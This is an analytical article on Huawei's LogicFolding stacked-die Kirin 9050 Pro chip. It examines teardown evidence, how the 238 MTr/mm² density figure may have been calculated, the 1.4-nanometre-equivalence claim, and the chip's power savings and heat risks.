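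### A cache die under a logic die, or blocks folded in two?

These findings have led to two different descriptions of the chip. In one, Huawei put a memory die under a logic die, much as AMD does with its stacked cache, but with finer connections. In the other, Huawei folded every major block across both dies.

Analysts had expected a more radical division of circuits between the layers. Global Semi Research's *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (2026), published on the day of the May keynote, called the method "cell-to-cell folding, not die-to-die stacking" and described dividing circuits down to single gates and flip-flops. In *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, published five months later, Downing (2026) described the lower die as "mostly cache and I/O" and asked how much logic Huawei had actually stacked.

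The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because fetching data from a level 1 cache is itself a critical path. In the Kirin 9050 Pro, the fetch would work roughly as follows. The load/store unit on the upper die calculates an address and sends it down through the bond. On the lower die, a decoder selects a row, the cells discharge their bit lines, and sense amplifiers read those lines. Comparison gates check that the data belongs to the right address. The data then goes back up through the bond to the execution units. The decoder and comparison gates are ordinary logic, so this path has logic gates on both dies even if the lower one holds mostly memory.

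Huawei uses this path as its example. Xu Songyu, who manages phone-chip products in Huawei's semiconductor business, told reporters in October that typical critical paths run between a processor core and its level 1 and level 2 caches. Folding lets Huawei lay out these circuits on both tiers, according to 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*. In that account, he did not mention splitting an arithmetic unit or any other pure logic.

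The comparison with AMD is also weakest for the path from core to cache. AMD's stacked cache extends the level 3 cache, which takes tens of clock cycles to return data, so a slightly longer path matters little. Programs use the level 1 cache constantly, and it has to return data within a few cycles. Moving it to another die makes sense only if signals get through the bond faster than they would cross a planar core. That was probably the case here. A one-megabyte level 2 cache, a typical size for a large core, would be almost 700 micrometres wide. On a planar chip, the wires to its far side would have to cross that whole width, whereas most of the cache is much closer to a core directly above it.

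The claim that every major block spans both dies therefore seems well supported, even though it comes from a single teardown. But it does not show that Huawei folded much logic cell by cell, because a block can also span both dies by having its memory on one and its logic on the other.

Huawei says its fastest core takes up 62.5% of its predecessor's area, which is consistent with that simpler arrangement. If the level 1 and level 2 caches occupied 37.5% of the old core, a plausible share, moving only the caches to the lower die would produce this figure. The remaining logic would also sit closer together, which could explain the 20% reduction in wire length. Huawei has not specified whether the old core's area includes its caches, and it may have changed the core's design in other ways, so this only shows that the simpler arrangement is possible.

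The size of the lower die suggests that it holds more than memory. If memory cells took up half of its 120.65 square millimetres, and decoders, sense amplifiers and gaps took up the other half, the die could hold about 280 megabytes. The older chip had a system cache of 12 megabytes and some smaller caches. If all the memory in the new chip came to 50 megabytes, which is a generous guess, it would take up about 23 square millimetres. Input/output and analog circuits might take up another 30, and the keep-out zones around the through-silicon vias about 10, which would leave nearly half of the die for other circuits.

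Some of that space may be empty or hold capacitors that steady the power supply, since both dies have to be the same size even if Huawei can't fill them. The rest is probably logic, but it could consist of entire modules, such as the circuits that drive the display, and moving an entire module to another die is conventional block stacking.

The number of connections also suggests that they serve more than memory. If all 50 megabytes were in arrays of 256 rows and 256 columns, there would be about 6,400 arrays. At 150 signals each, connecting every array directly to the upper die would take nearly a million connections. This estimate is probably too high, because designers usually combine the outputs of several arrays before sending them on. Huawei reports more than 5 million signal connections. Even if each memory signal had a spare pad, more than half of the connections would serve something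 other than memory. The on-chip network could use some and folded logic could use many, but nobody outside Huawei has counted either.

Using two processes would make fine folding more difficult. Each process has its own library of standard cells, with different dimensions and speeds, so a gate moved from the upper tier to the lower one needs a different cell. Design software can take this into account, but logic on the lower tier would be slower and less dense, which would favor keeping most gates on the upper one. If the teardowns are right about the processes, "single continuous fabric" is a better description of how designers can connect the tiers than of what the tiers are made of.

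Tingbo He never claimed that Huawei had folded the whole first chip, and she expects later chips to progress from folding local critical paths to folding the whole design. 雷峰网 also reports that the plans for later Kirin chips include folding more modules. According to TechSoda, He's July paper puts the switch from dividing a chip by large blocks to dividing it by cells at the point where the bonding pitch matches the pitch of the top metal wires. The first chip's bonding pitch is about twice that. ZeR0's translation of the same paper gives a looser limit of three times the top metal pitch, which the chip meets. The stricter version fits the teardowns better. A fine enough pitch makes cell-by-cell folding possible but doesn't prove that Huawei used it widely.

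Huawei appears to have split most blocks of the Kirin 9050 Pro into computing logic on the upper die and memory on the lower die, then folded some additional paths more finely. This is more ambitious than adding a large cache to a finished processor, and it meets Huawei's broad definition of LogicFolding. It falls short of the cell-by-cell folding that Global Semi Research described in May, unless the lower die holds far more logic than the published images show.

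### How to find out how much logic is folded

The two possibilities would leave different traces in the silicon:

| What to examine | Mostly memory under logic | Much logic folded cell by cell |
|---|---|---|
| Logic on the lower die | Small areas, mainly beside the memory arrays | Large areas beneath the logic of the same block |
| Pads that carry signals | Mostly near memory arrays and the on-chip network | Spread across the logic |
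| Wires leading down from the pads | Run to memory | Run to ordinary gates |
| Paths between two flip-flops | Cross the bond on the way to or from memory | Also cross in the middle of a calculation |

The amount of logic on the lower die is the easiest to measure. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9020 (Huawei Mate 70 Series, N+2) Floorplan Analysis* gives separate totals for the area of logic, memory, input/output and analog circuits on the Kirin 9020, an older planar chip. The same totals for each die of the Kirin 9050 Pro would set an upper limit on the amount of folded logic. If logic covered only 5% of the lower die, for example, Huawei could not have folded much logic. If it covered half, the total would not show how much was folded, because that logic might belong to modules that sit entirely on the lower die.

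To find out which circuits are on which layer, a laboratory would have to trace the wires. It would separate the dies or grind one away, then remove the metal layers one by one and photograph each with an electron microscope. At the bond, it could tell working pads from dummy pads because a working pad has a metal connection to the wiring beneath it. Software could then follow the wires to the gates on each die. Doing this for billions of transistors would be extremely expensive, but a few small samples from the fastest core, the graphics processor and the neural processing unit would be enough for a useful estimate.

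Huawei could settle the matter much more easily, because its design software records the tier of every cell and the route of every connection. It could publish the share of logic cells on each tier and the number of connections between logic gates that cross the bond. It could also lay out the same processor core in three ways: on one tier, with only the caches moved to a second tier, and with the logic folded as well. The difference in clock speed between the last two layouts would show how much folding the logic adds.

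## What does the figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre measure?

Huawei says folding raised the transistor density of its phone chips by more than half, from 155 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²) in the planar Kirin 9030 Pro to 238 million in the folded chip. The first figure describes a single layer of silicon. Because the manufacturing process hardly changed, the second makes sense only if Huawei counted the transistors on both tiers and divided by the area of one. It measures how much circuitry fits within the chip's outline and doesn't measure how finely SMIC can print.

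### How engineers state density

Dividing a chip's transistor count by its area gives a density that depends on the design as well as the process. In the Kirin 9030, SMIC makes the large system cache and the fastest core's level 2 cache on the same process. If both use six transistors per bit, the measurements by Ahmad and Wagner imply about 160 million transistors per square millimetre in the system cache and about 111 million in the level 2 cache.

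To compare processes, engineers usually calculate density from the dimensions of standard cells. A common measure, named after the Intel engineer Mark Bohr, combines a small cell with a large one:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop / its area)

A scan flip-flop is a flip-flop with extra circuitry for testing the chip. Ahmad and Wagner report 113.4 MTr/mm² for SMIC's N+3 process by this measure.

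Tingbo He uses a simpler formula in her May paper:

density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

The gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next along a row of cells, and the cell height is the height of the row. Each gate crosses the whole row and controls two transistors, one of each type used in logic circuits. A strip of the row one gate pitch wide therefore holds two transistors.

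Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch of 57 nanometres and a cell height of 228 nanometres in the Kirin 9030 Pro. A strip one gate pitch wide and one cell high covers 57 × 228 = 12,996 square nanometres. Two transistors in that area give a density of 154 MTr/mm², almost exactly Huawei's figure of 155. For the older N+2 process, they report a cell height of 252 nanometres, and the gate pitch works out at about 63 nanometres, so the same calculation gives 126 MTr/mm².

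Huawei's formula gives higher figures than Bohr's because it assumes that every strip contains two transistors. But neighbouring cells need a gap between them, which takes up a strip. A NAND gate has four transistors in two strips, plus one strip for the gap, so it fills four of six possible places. A flip-flop leaves a smaller share of places empty because it has many more transistors for each gap. Ahmad and Wagner's results fit a flip-flop with 32 transistors in 19 strips, which makes Bohr's measure 0.737 times Huawei's.

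The same ratio holds for TSMC's N3, a 3-nanometre-class process. *MediaTek Dimensity 9500* (Kurnal, 2025) lists a gate pitch of 48 nanometres, a cell height of 143 nanometres and a density of 214.7 million transistors per square millimetre for N3's densest cells. Huawei's formula would give 291 million for the same dimensions.

| Process (one tier) | Gate pitch × cell height | Huawei's formula | Bohr's measure |
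|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 × 252 nm | 126 | 93 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 × 228 nm | 154 | 113 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 × 240 nm | 146 | 108 |
| TSMC N3, densest cells | 48 × 143 nm | 291 | 215 |

Either measure is good enough for comparing processes, as long as the figures all come from the same column. Much of the confusion about Huawei's targets comes from mixing the two measures.

### Why one tier cannot reach 238

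For the formula to give 238 million transistors per square millimetre on a single tier, each strip would have to shrink from about 13,000 square nanometres to 8,400. If the gate pitch stayed the same, the cell height would have to fall from 228 nanometres to 147. That is close to the height of the densest N3 cells, which TSMC makes with EUV machines.

Shrinking both dimensions doesn't make this much easier. In Nenni's forum thread *The Truth Behind Huawei's 1.4nm LogicFolding Claim*, one participant calculated that a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and a cell height of 168 nanometres would give 238 million transistors per square millimetre. Ahmad and Wagner describe a hypothetical SMIC process two generations beyond N+3, with some of the wiring moved to the back of the wafer. Even that process would have a gate pitch of 53 nanometres and a cell height of 170 nanometres, for which Huawei's formula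 gives only 222 million.

Tingbo He says that Huawei achieved the gain "at a fixed device node", through a three-dimensional rearrangement. The extra transistors must therefore be on the second tier. But the densities of two tiers add up to more than Huawei's figure of 238 MTr/mm². Two N+3 tiers would total 310 MTr/mm², and an N+3 tier above an N+2 tier, the combination the teardowns suggest, would total 281. Huawei's figure is 77% of the first total and 85% of the second.

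### How did Huawei arrive at 238?

The May paper gives the formula and the result but not the steps between them. TrendForce's and TechSoda's accounts of the July version report the density gain but not its derivation. Several calculations give a figure near 238, but none is clearly the one Huawei used.

| Possible calculation | MTr/mm² |
|---|---|
| Two full N+3 tiers | 310 |
| Full N+3 tier and full N+2 tier | 281 |
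| The same, without the 8% of the lower die lost to keep-out zones | 271 |
| The old core's transistors in 62.5% of the area | 248 |
| Full N+3 tier and N+2 tier at 68% utilisation | 241 |
| Two N+3 tiers, both at 68% utilisation | 211 |
| N+3 tier and N+2 tier, both at 68% utilisation | 191 |

Area utilisation is the share of the available area that cells fill. Designers leave the rest empty to make room for wires. Tingbo He mentions a utilisation of 68% for "Kirin SoC design" directly after her formula, but she cannot have applied it to the planar chip, since the formula gives a density of 155 without it and only 105 with it. Applying the 68% only to the lower tier gives 241, which is close to 238, but there is no obvious reason to treat the two tiers differently.

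Participants in Nenni's discussion also describe a Huawei slide that gives a utilisation of 60 to 75% and adds a "DTCO" factor to the formula. DTCO (design-technology co-optimization) means adjusting the cells and the manufacturing process to suit each other. If the published formula leaves out such a factor, nobody outside Huawei can reproduce the result from it.

A more physical and plausible explanation is that the figure describes the smaller processor core, not the whole chip. If the core kept all its transistors and shrank to 62.5% of its old area, its density would rise to 248 million transistors per square millimetre. If folding also removed 4% of the transistors, because shorter wires need fewer repeaters and clock buffers, the density would be 238 million.

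The 62.5% cannot describe the whole chip, because each die of the Kirin 9050 Pro covers 120.65 square millimetres, or 86% of the planar chip's area. TechSoda nevertheless refers to the "core die area".

If 238 MTr/mm² describes the whole chip, the lower tier has to add 83 MTr/mm² to the upper tier's 155. That is two thirds of what a full tier of N+2 logic could hold, which is a lot for a die that Downing describes as mostly cache and input/output circuits. Ahmad and Wagner's figures imply a density of about 132 MTr/mm² in an N+2 system cache, but even 50 megabytes of cache, a generous estimate, would contribute only about 21 of the 83 MTr/mm². Logic would have to supply most of the rest and fill about half of the lower die.

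How Huawei got from two tiers to 238 therefore remains unexplained. A transistor count for each die would settle the matter, but the May paper gives none. It also rounds the gain generously: an increase from 155 to 238 is 53.5%, whereas the abstract says 55%. (Starting from the formula's unrounded 153.9 would give 54.6%, which may be the reason.)

### Floor plan or silicon?

The usual objection is that Huawei changed which area it counts in "transistors per square millimetre". In *Cut Off From EUV By US Sanctions, Huawei Is Redefining Moore's Law*, Zafar quotes the analyst Ian Cutress asking, "are you talking about the floor plan or the silicon used?" Cutress compared the folded chip to a three-bedroom bungalow whose owner adds an upper floor with three more bedrooms. A town planner would say that the density had doubled because the house still covers the same land, while a builder would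 say that it had stayed the same because the floor area had doubled too. Most of the chip industry uses the builder's method and divides by the total area of silicon.

Ahmad and Wagner make the same point with a rival's chip, AMD's MI450X. This AI accelerator has a top die made on TSMC's N2 process above a base die made on N3P. When they add the densities of the two dies, as Huawei does with its tiers, they get a theoretical 460.2 MTr/mm² in 2026.

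The figure of 460 uses Bohr's measure, so it isn't directly comparable with Huawei's 238. N3P is an improved version of N3, whose densest cells reach 215 by Bohr's measure. The N2 die would supply the other 245 or so, which is reasonable for a newer process. The table shows both chips and Huawei's roadmap on both scales.

| Transistors per mm² of footprint, in millions | Bohr's measure | Huawei's formula |
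|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro (planar) | 113 | 154 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 175 | 238 |
| Huawei's roadmap for 2030 | 215 | 292 |
| Huawei's target for 2031 | 295 | 400 |
| AMD MI450X | 460 | 625 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Huawei, because AMD's figure is calculated as if both dies were full of the densest logic, while Huawei's 238 is 23% below the full sum of 310 for its two tiers. But reducing AMD's figure by the same 23% would still leave about 350 on Bohr's measure, which is twice the density of the Kirin 9050 Pro and more than Huawei hopes to reach in 2031.

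The objection is convincing against any claim that Huawei has caught up in manufacturing, but it doesn't show that AMD's chip benefits from stacking in the same way. A chip can have a high density per footprint even if its two dies exchange little data, and the figure can't be used to tell whether the second tier shortened any critical path.

### What a smaller footprint is worth

Huawei has a good reply, which is that the length of a chip's wires depends on its footprint and not on how much silicon the manufacturer used. Because wire length falls roughly with the square root of the area, a rise in density from 155 to 238 should shorten the average wire by

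1 − √(155 / 238) ≈ 19%

Tingbo He's May paper gives a larger reduction, about 30% for a representative core, although that figure may cover only the clock network. TrendForce's report on her September paper gives about 20% for typical cores, which is close to the estimate. The rise in density could therefore account for the September figure but not the May one.

TechSoda suggests that the smaller core could also free space in the phone for a larger battery. This benefit is probably small. In the Kirin 9030, the memory chips sit above the processor in the same package, so a smaller processor die doesn't necessarily make the package smaller. According to IT之家, the new die is also only slightly smaller than the 122-square-millimetre die of the Kirin 9030S, another version of the older chip.

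Huawei seems to have used most of the gain to add circuits instead. If both density figures apply to whole chips, the Kirin 9050 Pro has about a third more transistors than its predecessor:

(238 × 120.65) / (155 × 140) ≈ 1.32

IT之家 reports that Huawei doubled the graphics processor's computing units and cache, so an increase of this size is believable. A planar chip with the same number of transistors on the same process would cover about 185 square millimetres, and signals would travel further to cross it.

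### Density per square millimetre of silicon

A chip's cost depends mainly on how much silicon the factory has to process, and folding lowered the number of transistors per square millimetre of silicon. The Kirin 9050 Pro has two square millimetres of silicon for every square millimetre of footprint, so Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint is equivalent to 119 million per square millimetre of silicon. That is 23% less than the planar chip's 155 million, and slightly less than the 126 million of a full N+2 tier. Each transistor takes up about 30% more silicon than in the planar chip.

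A cheaper lower wafer could make up for this. Suppose an N+3 wafer costs 1 unit and the lower wafer, including the bonding, costs c. Before any losses from faulty chips, the cost per transistor falls only if

(1 + c) / 238 < 1 / 155

which means that c has to be below about 0.54. The lower wafer and the bonding together would have to cost little more than half as much as an N+3 wafer. Huawei has not published its wafer costs, so it is impossible to say whether the Kirin 9050 Pro meets this condition. If Huawei made both tiers on N+3, it clearly would not.

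Wccftech's *Huawei Adopts “LogicFolding Design” Technology For Its Future Kirin Chipsets* (2026) reports that Huawei also promised a 30% reduction in cost. The article does not say what Huawei compared. The baseline can hardly be the planar Kirin's cost per transistor, because c would then have to be about 0.07, and even an old wafer costs far more than 7% of a new one. Huawei may have meant a reduction from the cost of reaching the same density by shrinking the transistors further without EUV, which would be very expensive.

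Shrinking transistors used to improve both kinds of density. When SMIC went from N+2 to N+3, the number of transistors per square millimetre rose 22%, whether measured by silicon area or by footprint. Tingbo He writes that a gain as large as the one from folding used to take three years of shrinking. That is fair for footprint density, and perhaps modest, since at SMIC's pace between the 2023 and 2025 chips the same gain would have taken about four years. But shrinking also let Huawei put more transistors on each wafer, which folding does not.

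### What "equivalent to 1.4 nanometres" means

Huawei (2026) expects its high-end chips of 2031 to have a transistor density "equivalent to 14 Å (1.4 nm) processes". This means a stack of tiers would hold as many transistors per square millimetre of footprint as a single tier made on a 1.4-nanometre-class process.

The numbers fit this reading. TSMC says its A14 process will fit over 20% more logic into a given area than N2. If N2 has a density of about 245 on Bohr's measure, as the AMD figure implies, A14 would reach about 295. Huawei's target of 400 also converts to 295 on that measure.

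Neither SMIC nor TSMC will print features 1.4 nanometres wide, but some early coverage did not make this clear. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) concluded that if Huawei could mass-produce "1.4nm semiconductors", it would contradict the industry's view that advanced chips require EUV. Stacking two tiers made with an older process does not show whether that view is right. According to a news report reproduced in Nenni's discussion, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the method more accurately when he said that stacking lets Huawei double, triple or quadruple the number of transistors without shrinking them.

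Equal density would not bring equal speed or power use either. A transistor made on an older process needs a higher voltage to switch at a given speed, and stacking another transistor above it doesn't change that. Folding saves energy in the wires, which may compensate for part of the difference, but the density figure doesn't show how much. The stack would also need at least two processed wafers to match the density TSMC achieves with one. TSMC's customers can stack A14 dies as well, which would raise their density per footprint far above Huawei's target.

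### Are the targets 295 or 400, and for 2031 or 2035?

Huawei aims for more than 400 MTr/mm² by 2031. Tingbo He gave that figure in her keynote in May, according to Silicon Semiconductor and Wccftech.

The figure of 295 for 2031 is Huawei's target of 400 converted to Bohr's measure (400 × 0.737 = 295). Ahmad and Wagner converted Huawei's roadmap to compare it with other manufacturers' processes. TechSoda then cited 295 as Huawei's density target without mentioning the conversion, which makes it look like a lower, competing target.

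The later date comes from the LogicFolding section of Tingbo He's May paper, which projects that density will rise "toward 400 MTr/mm² and beyond" from 2026 to 2035. The section does not give the year in which density will reach 400, so it is compatible with the 2031 date in the keynote and the paper's closing pages, with further growth until 2035. However, someone who read only that section could reasonably take 400 as the goal for 2035. Huawei apparently kept this wording in the July version.

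Density does not rise steadily towards the target. Converted back to Huawei's formula, Ahmad and Wagner's version of the roadmap rises from 238 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026 to about 292 million in 2030, or roughly 5% a year, and then jumps by 37% the following year. They infer that this jump would require a third tier, some use of EUV or a much denser process for each tier.

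## Does the folded chip use less power, and does it overheat?

Packing more transistors under each square millimetre also concentrates the heat. If Huawei had folded the fastest core of the Kirin 9030 Pro into 62.5% of its old area and changed nothing else, the same heat would have had to leave through a smaller surface. The core's power density (its power divided by its area) would have risen by 60%.

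Heat has been the main objection to LogicFolding since Huawei presented it. The analyst Tian Feng told 财联社 that most critics at the May conference raised it. Hutcheson wrote that ideas for stacking logic had existed for five decades "with little traction due to cost and thermal issues", and he asked how Huawei was dealing with the heat. Caixin (2026) cites Intel's Lakefield, a 2020 laptop processor with one die on top of another, as a precedent and blames its failure on heat and low yields. Lakefield was also slow for its price, so heat may not have been the deciding factor.

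### How a stacked chip can overheat

How hot a phone gets as a whole depends on the total power used by everything inside it, so stacking makes a difference only if it changes that total. A typical phone can give off only about 3 to 5 watts continuously without becoming uncomfortable to hold.

A small part of the chip can also overheat while the rest stays cool. Whether this happens depends on the power density there and how easily the heat can escape. In both cases, the phone lowers the chip's clock speed to prevent damage, which makes the phone slower.

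Stacking makes hot spots worse even at the same power density. On a planar chip, heat passes from the transistors straight into the silicon, which conducts it well. The two dies of the Kirin 9050 Pro face each other, so heat that leaves the lower tier upwards has to cross the wiring layers of both dies. These consist largely of insulator, and a glass-like insulator conducts heat about a hundred times worse than silicon. The temperature difference across a layer is

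ΔT = q · d / k

where q is the heat flowing through each unit of area, d the thickness of the layer and k its thermal conductivity. With illustrative values of 1 watt per square millimetre, 10 micrometres of wiring and a conductivity of 1 watt per metre per degree, the lower tier would be 10 degrees hotter than the upper one. Copper wires and bonded pads would reduce the difference, and some heat can leave downwards through the package instead.

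The lower die is also very thin, and thin silicon spreads heat sideways from a hot spot much less well than thick silicon. Ten degrees can matter in a phone that is already close to its temperature limit.

### Huawei's reply: shorter wires and lower voltage

Tingbo He's September paper is mostly about how much heat the chip produces in the first place. She writes that on a chip, as in a working day, "it is the travel that burns the majority of the energy", meaning the movement of data between circuits.

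Most of a chip's power goes into charging and discharging its wires and transistors. Engineers call this dynamic power and calculate it as

P = a · C · V² · f

where C is the capacitance of the circuit, a the share of it that switches on an average clock tick, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. The rest is leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are off. According to Wallstreetcn, Tingbo He puts dynamic power at about 90% of the total in typical phone use and says that wires now account for more of the capacitance than transistors do. TrendForce adds her estimate that moving data uses more than 80% of the energy in a module of the chip.

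Shorter wires use less power because they have less capacitance, but this direct saving is modest. If wires use 80% of the chip's power and become 20% shorter, total power falls by 16%. Huawei reports savings several times as large, so most of the reduction must come from something else.

The power saving comes mainly from lower voltage. When signals arrive early, a designer can lower the supply voltage and let the transistors switch more slowly. The energy per switch falls with the square of the voltage. *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed* (Zhou, 2026), a detailed English account of the paper, calls voltage "the real lever".

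The table gives Huawei's measurements at equal performance, with the Kirin 9030 Pro as the baseline. The core's voltages come from TechSoda's report on the July paper, and most of the other figures come from the September paper.

| Circuit | Clock | Voltage | Power | Power density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest processor core | −9% | 1.1 to 0.9 V | −41% | −6% |
| Graphics processor | – | about 0.2 V lower | −58% | – |
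| Neural processing unit | −63% | 0.85 to 0.55 V | −66% | −73% |
| Digital signal processor | – | – | −25% | +24% |

### Where the processor core's saving comes from

Lowering the voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 volts multiplies the energy of each switch by

(0.9 / 1.1)² ≈ 0.67

so this step alone saves about 33%. For power to fall by 41%, to 0.59 of its old value, the core must also charge less capacitance to do the same work. Since 0.59 / 0.67 is 0.88, it needs about 12% less.

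The lower clock explains most of that 12%. According to Wallstreetcn, the folded core matches its predecessor's performance at a 9% lower frequency, which would be about 2.5 gigahertz instead of 2.75. It therefore needs 9% fewer ticks for the same work, while the capacitance it charges per tick has fallen by only about 3%. The core probably gets more done per tick because its caches now lie directly beneath it, so it spends fewer ticks waiting for data. Huawei may also have enlarged the caches or improved the core in ways unrelated to folding.

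These numbers fit Huawei's other claims. The folded core runs at 3.1 gigahertz on 1.1 volts and, by this calculation, at about 2.5 gigahertz on 0.9 volts. Voltage and clock speed both fall by nearly a fifth, which is plausible for transistors in this range.

Zhou reports that the core's power fell by 41% in Huawei's internal test but by only 23% on Geekbench 6, a widely used public benchmark based on everyday tasks such as compressing files and editing photographs. On Geekbench, the core therefore uses 77% of the old power, nearly a third more than the 59% implied by the internal test. If the capacitance charged for the same work still fell by 12%, the voltage would have dropped only to about 1.03 volts. Huawei has not described its internal test, so the Geekbench figure is a safer guide to ordinary use.

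An outside measurement falls between the two. Geekerwan found that the chip's processor used over 30% less power than its predecessor's at the same clock speed, according to 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026). This is the strongest independent evidence that the saving is real. 快科技 adds that neither the manufacturing process nor the design of the cores had changed greatly, which makes folding the most likely cause. But factories usually keep improving a process after its first year, and better transistors on the same node could also have allowed a lower voltage. Geekerwan's test cannot separate the effect of folding from the effect of better transistors.

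### The AI unit: folding or a bigger design?

The neural processing unit (NPU) has the largest saving, but Huawei also changed it the most. According to Zhou, the old unit had one large core and two small, power-saving cores, while the new unit has four large cores. At full speed, the new unit performs 70 trillion operations per second (TOPS), compared with 29 for the old one.

Huawei measured power with both units at 29 TOPS. The new one reaches that speed with a clock 63% lower, so it does 2.7 times as much work on each tick. A slower clock allows a lower voltage, and going from 0.85 to 0.55 volts reduces the energy of each switch to

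(0.55 / 0.85)² ≈ 0.42

The lower voltage alone cuts power by 58%, to 0.42 of the old value. The reported power is 0.34 of it, and 0.34 / 0.42 is 0.81, so the capacitance charged per operation fell by about 19%.

A planar chip with an equally wide AI unit, running at the same 0.55 volts, would therefore have saved 58%. Shorter wires can directly account for at most the remaining 19% reduction, and the change from small cores to large ones may explain part of that. Folding may also have helped the unit reach 0.55 volts, though a 63% lower clock speed leaves plenty of spare time in each cycle anyway.

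Folding also made room for a larger AI unit. Huawei's figures imply that the unit's footprint grew by about 26%, since its power fell to 34% of the previous level and its power density to 27%. With two tiers, it could have up to 2.5 times as much silicon as before, close to the 2.7-fold increase in work per clock tick. The new unit saves energy largely because it is much bigger and can therefore run more slowly. A manufacturer could do the same on a planar chip by making the chip larger, but it would need longer wires.

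This also weakens one argument for Huawei's explanation. Zhou sees a "fingerprint" in the order of the savings, because the AI unit and the graphics processor move the most data and saved the most. But these circuits are also the best suited to dividing work among extra units, and Huawei gave both of them extra units, so the order would be the same if parallel hardware had produced most of the gain. To separate the effects, Huawei would have to test a planar version of the new AI unit.

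Huawei will find it hard to save more energy by lowering the voltage again. Transistors are already slow at 0.55 volts, and if the voltage drops much further, memory cells begin to lose data or fail to store new data. A future AI unit running at 0.45 volts would use a third less energy per operation than at 0.55 volts, but Huawei would have to keep the circuits working and add even more of them to make up for the lower speed.

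The graphics result is harder to analyse because the reports give only the voltage drop, about 200 millivolts, and not the starting voltage. Huawei ran the test at 61 frames per second, and the new graphics processor has twice as many computing units as the old one, so it could also run more slowly and still reach that frame rate.

Huawei has since published a lower figure for graphics. Its product data of 10 November, in 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026), list efficiency gains of 41% for the large core, 45% for graphics and 66% for the AI unit. The 41% and 66% figures are the same as the September power savings, so they can't also be gains in work per watt, because using 66% less power for the same work would nearly triple work per watt. A 45% gain in work per watt for graphics would mean 31% less power. Even if Huawei meant 45% less power, that is well below the earlier 58%, perhaps because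 it tested a different game or a higher frame rate.

### When folding concentrates the heat

The digital signal processor, which handles continuous streams such as sound, shows that the critics had a point. In the first folded chip it uses 25% less power but takes up 40% less area, so its power density becomes

0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25

times the old one. Huawei reports an increase of 24%, which agrees allowing for rounding. A signal processor uses little power, so this one is unlikely to overheat, but the same arithmetic applies to any folded circuit. Power density falls only if folding removes a larger share of the power than of the area.

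The fastest core only just passes this test, using 41% less power in 37.5% less area. But with the 23% power saving on Geekbench 6, its power density would rise by about 23%, almost as much as the signal processor's.

Huawei redesigned the signal processor for the Kirin 2027. 财联社 reports that it uses 47% less power than the planar version and has a lower power density, so its area must be more than 53% of the planar version's. At 60%, for example, the power density would be about 12% lower. This result comes from test silicon, though 雷峰网 reported in October that the Kirin 2027 had met expectations in its tests so far.

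According to Zhou's summary, Tingbo He concludes that stacking doesn't have to raise power density, which is up to the designer. That is true, but spreading a circuit out to cool it reduces transistor density and lengthens some of the wires. Density and temperature therefore have to be judged together, and Huawei's target of more than 400 million transistors per square millimetre will make the compromise harder.

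Huawei also reduces hot spots through the layout. According to 快科技's *3D堆叠不会烧！华为韬定律用实测数据反驳3D堆叠发热论* (2026), the designers avoided folding high-power circuits, spaced power-hungry blocks apart and put the hottest ones where heat escapes most easily. They also staggered blocks on different tiers so that a hot one has something cooler above or below it.

The teardown evidence fits this approach, since most of the computing logic is on the upper die with caches beneath it. A cache produces much less heat per square millimetre than an arithmetic unit, because only a small part of it switches at any moment. The logic above does heat the cache, which increases its leakage.

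The layout rules limit how far Huawei can fold. The circuits that would benefit most from a faster clock are often the ones that use the most power, and keeping them flat leaves their wires long. Two hot blocks that exchange a lot of data would ideally sit one above the other, but staggering moves them apart. This is probably one reason Huawei folded the processor core so cautiously. Wallstreetcn reports that Tingbo He expects the core to need another three to five years of work on design, software and testing.

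### What equal-performance comparisons leave out

A chip is most likely to overheat at full speed, which a comparison at equal performance leaves out. The folded core's top clock is nearly 13% higher than its predecessor's, at the same 1.1 volts. If the folded core charges 3% less capacitance per tick, as the earlier calculation suggests, it uses about 9% more power at full speed than the old core.

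Notebookcheck reports that the old core used about 4.5 watts. The table applies the different ratios to that figure.

| Folded core, compared with the planar core | Power | In watts | Power density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, Huawei's internal test | −41% | 2.7 | −6% |
| Equal performance, Geekbench 6 | −23% | 3.5 | +23% |
| Full speed, 3.1 gigahertz (estimate) | +9% | 4.9 | +75% |

The 75% figure probably overstates the danger because it averages the heat over the whole core, including its caches. If Huawei made the core smaller mainly by moving cool caches underneath, the hot arithmetic units still take up about as much area as before, and the heat there has risen only by the extra power and the heat from the caches below. Calculating the true increase would require a detailed heat map, which Huawei has not published. But the estimate shows that a folded core can produce more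 heat than its predecessor, in a smaller space, whenever an app runs it at full speed.

The AI unit behaves similarly. Zhou reports that its performance rises 141% and its power drops 66%, but it does not do both at once. The power saving applies at 29 TOPS. At 70 TOPS the unit needs 0.7 volts and, assuming the same capacitance per operation, would use about a third more power than the old unit at full speed. It would still do roughly 80% more work per watt.

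TrendForce reports that Tingbo He accepts the general point, warning that power could rise if designers used all the time saved to run a faster clock. Zhou quotes her as writing, "Time margin is the means; energy is the prize." The low power she measured for the Kirin 2026 therefore depends partly on the chosen clock speed.

Comparing the chips at 29 TOPS also favours the new one. The old AI unit had to run at full speed to reach that level, while the new one was at about 41% of its maximum. A chip needs its highest voltage at full speed, so the old unit was at its least efficient. At half that speed, the old unit could lower its voltage too, and the gap would be smaller. Phones spend most of the day at light loads, where leakage accounts for a larger share of the power. The folded chip has more transistors that can leak, unless it switches off the ones it isn't using.

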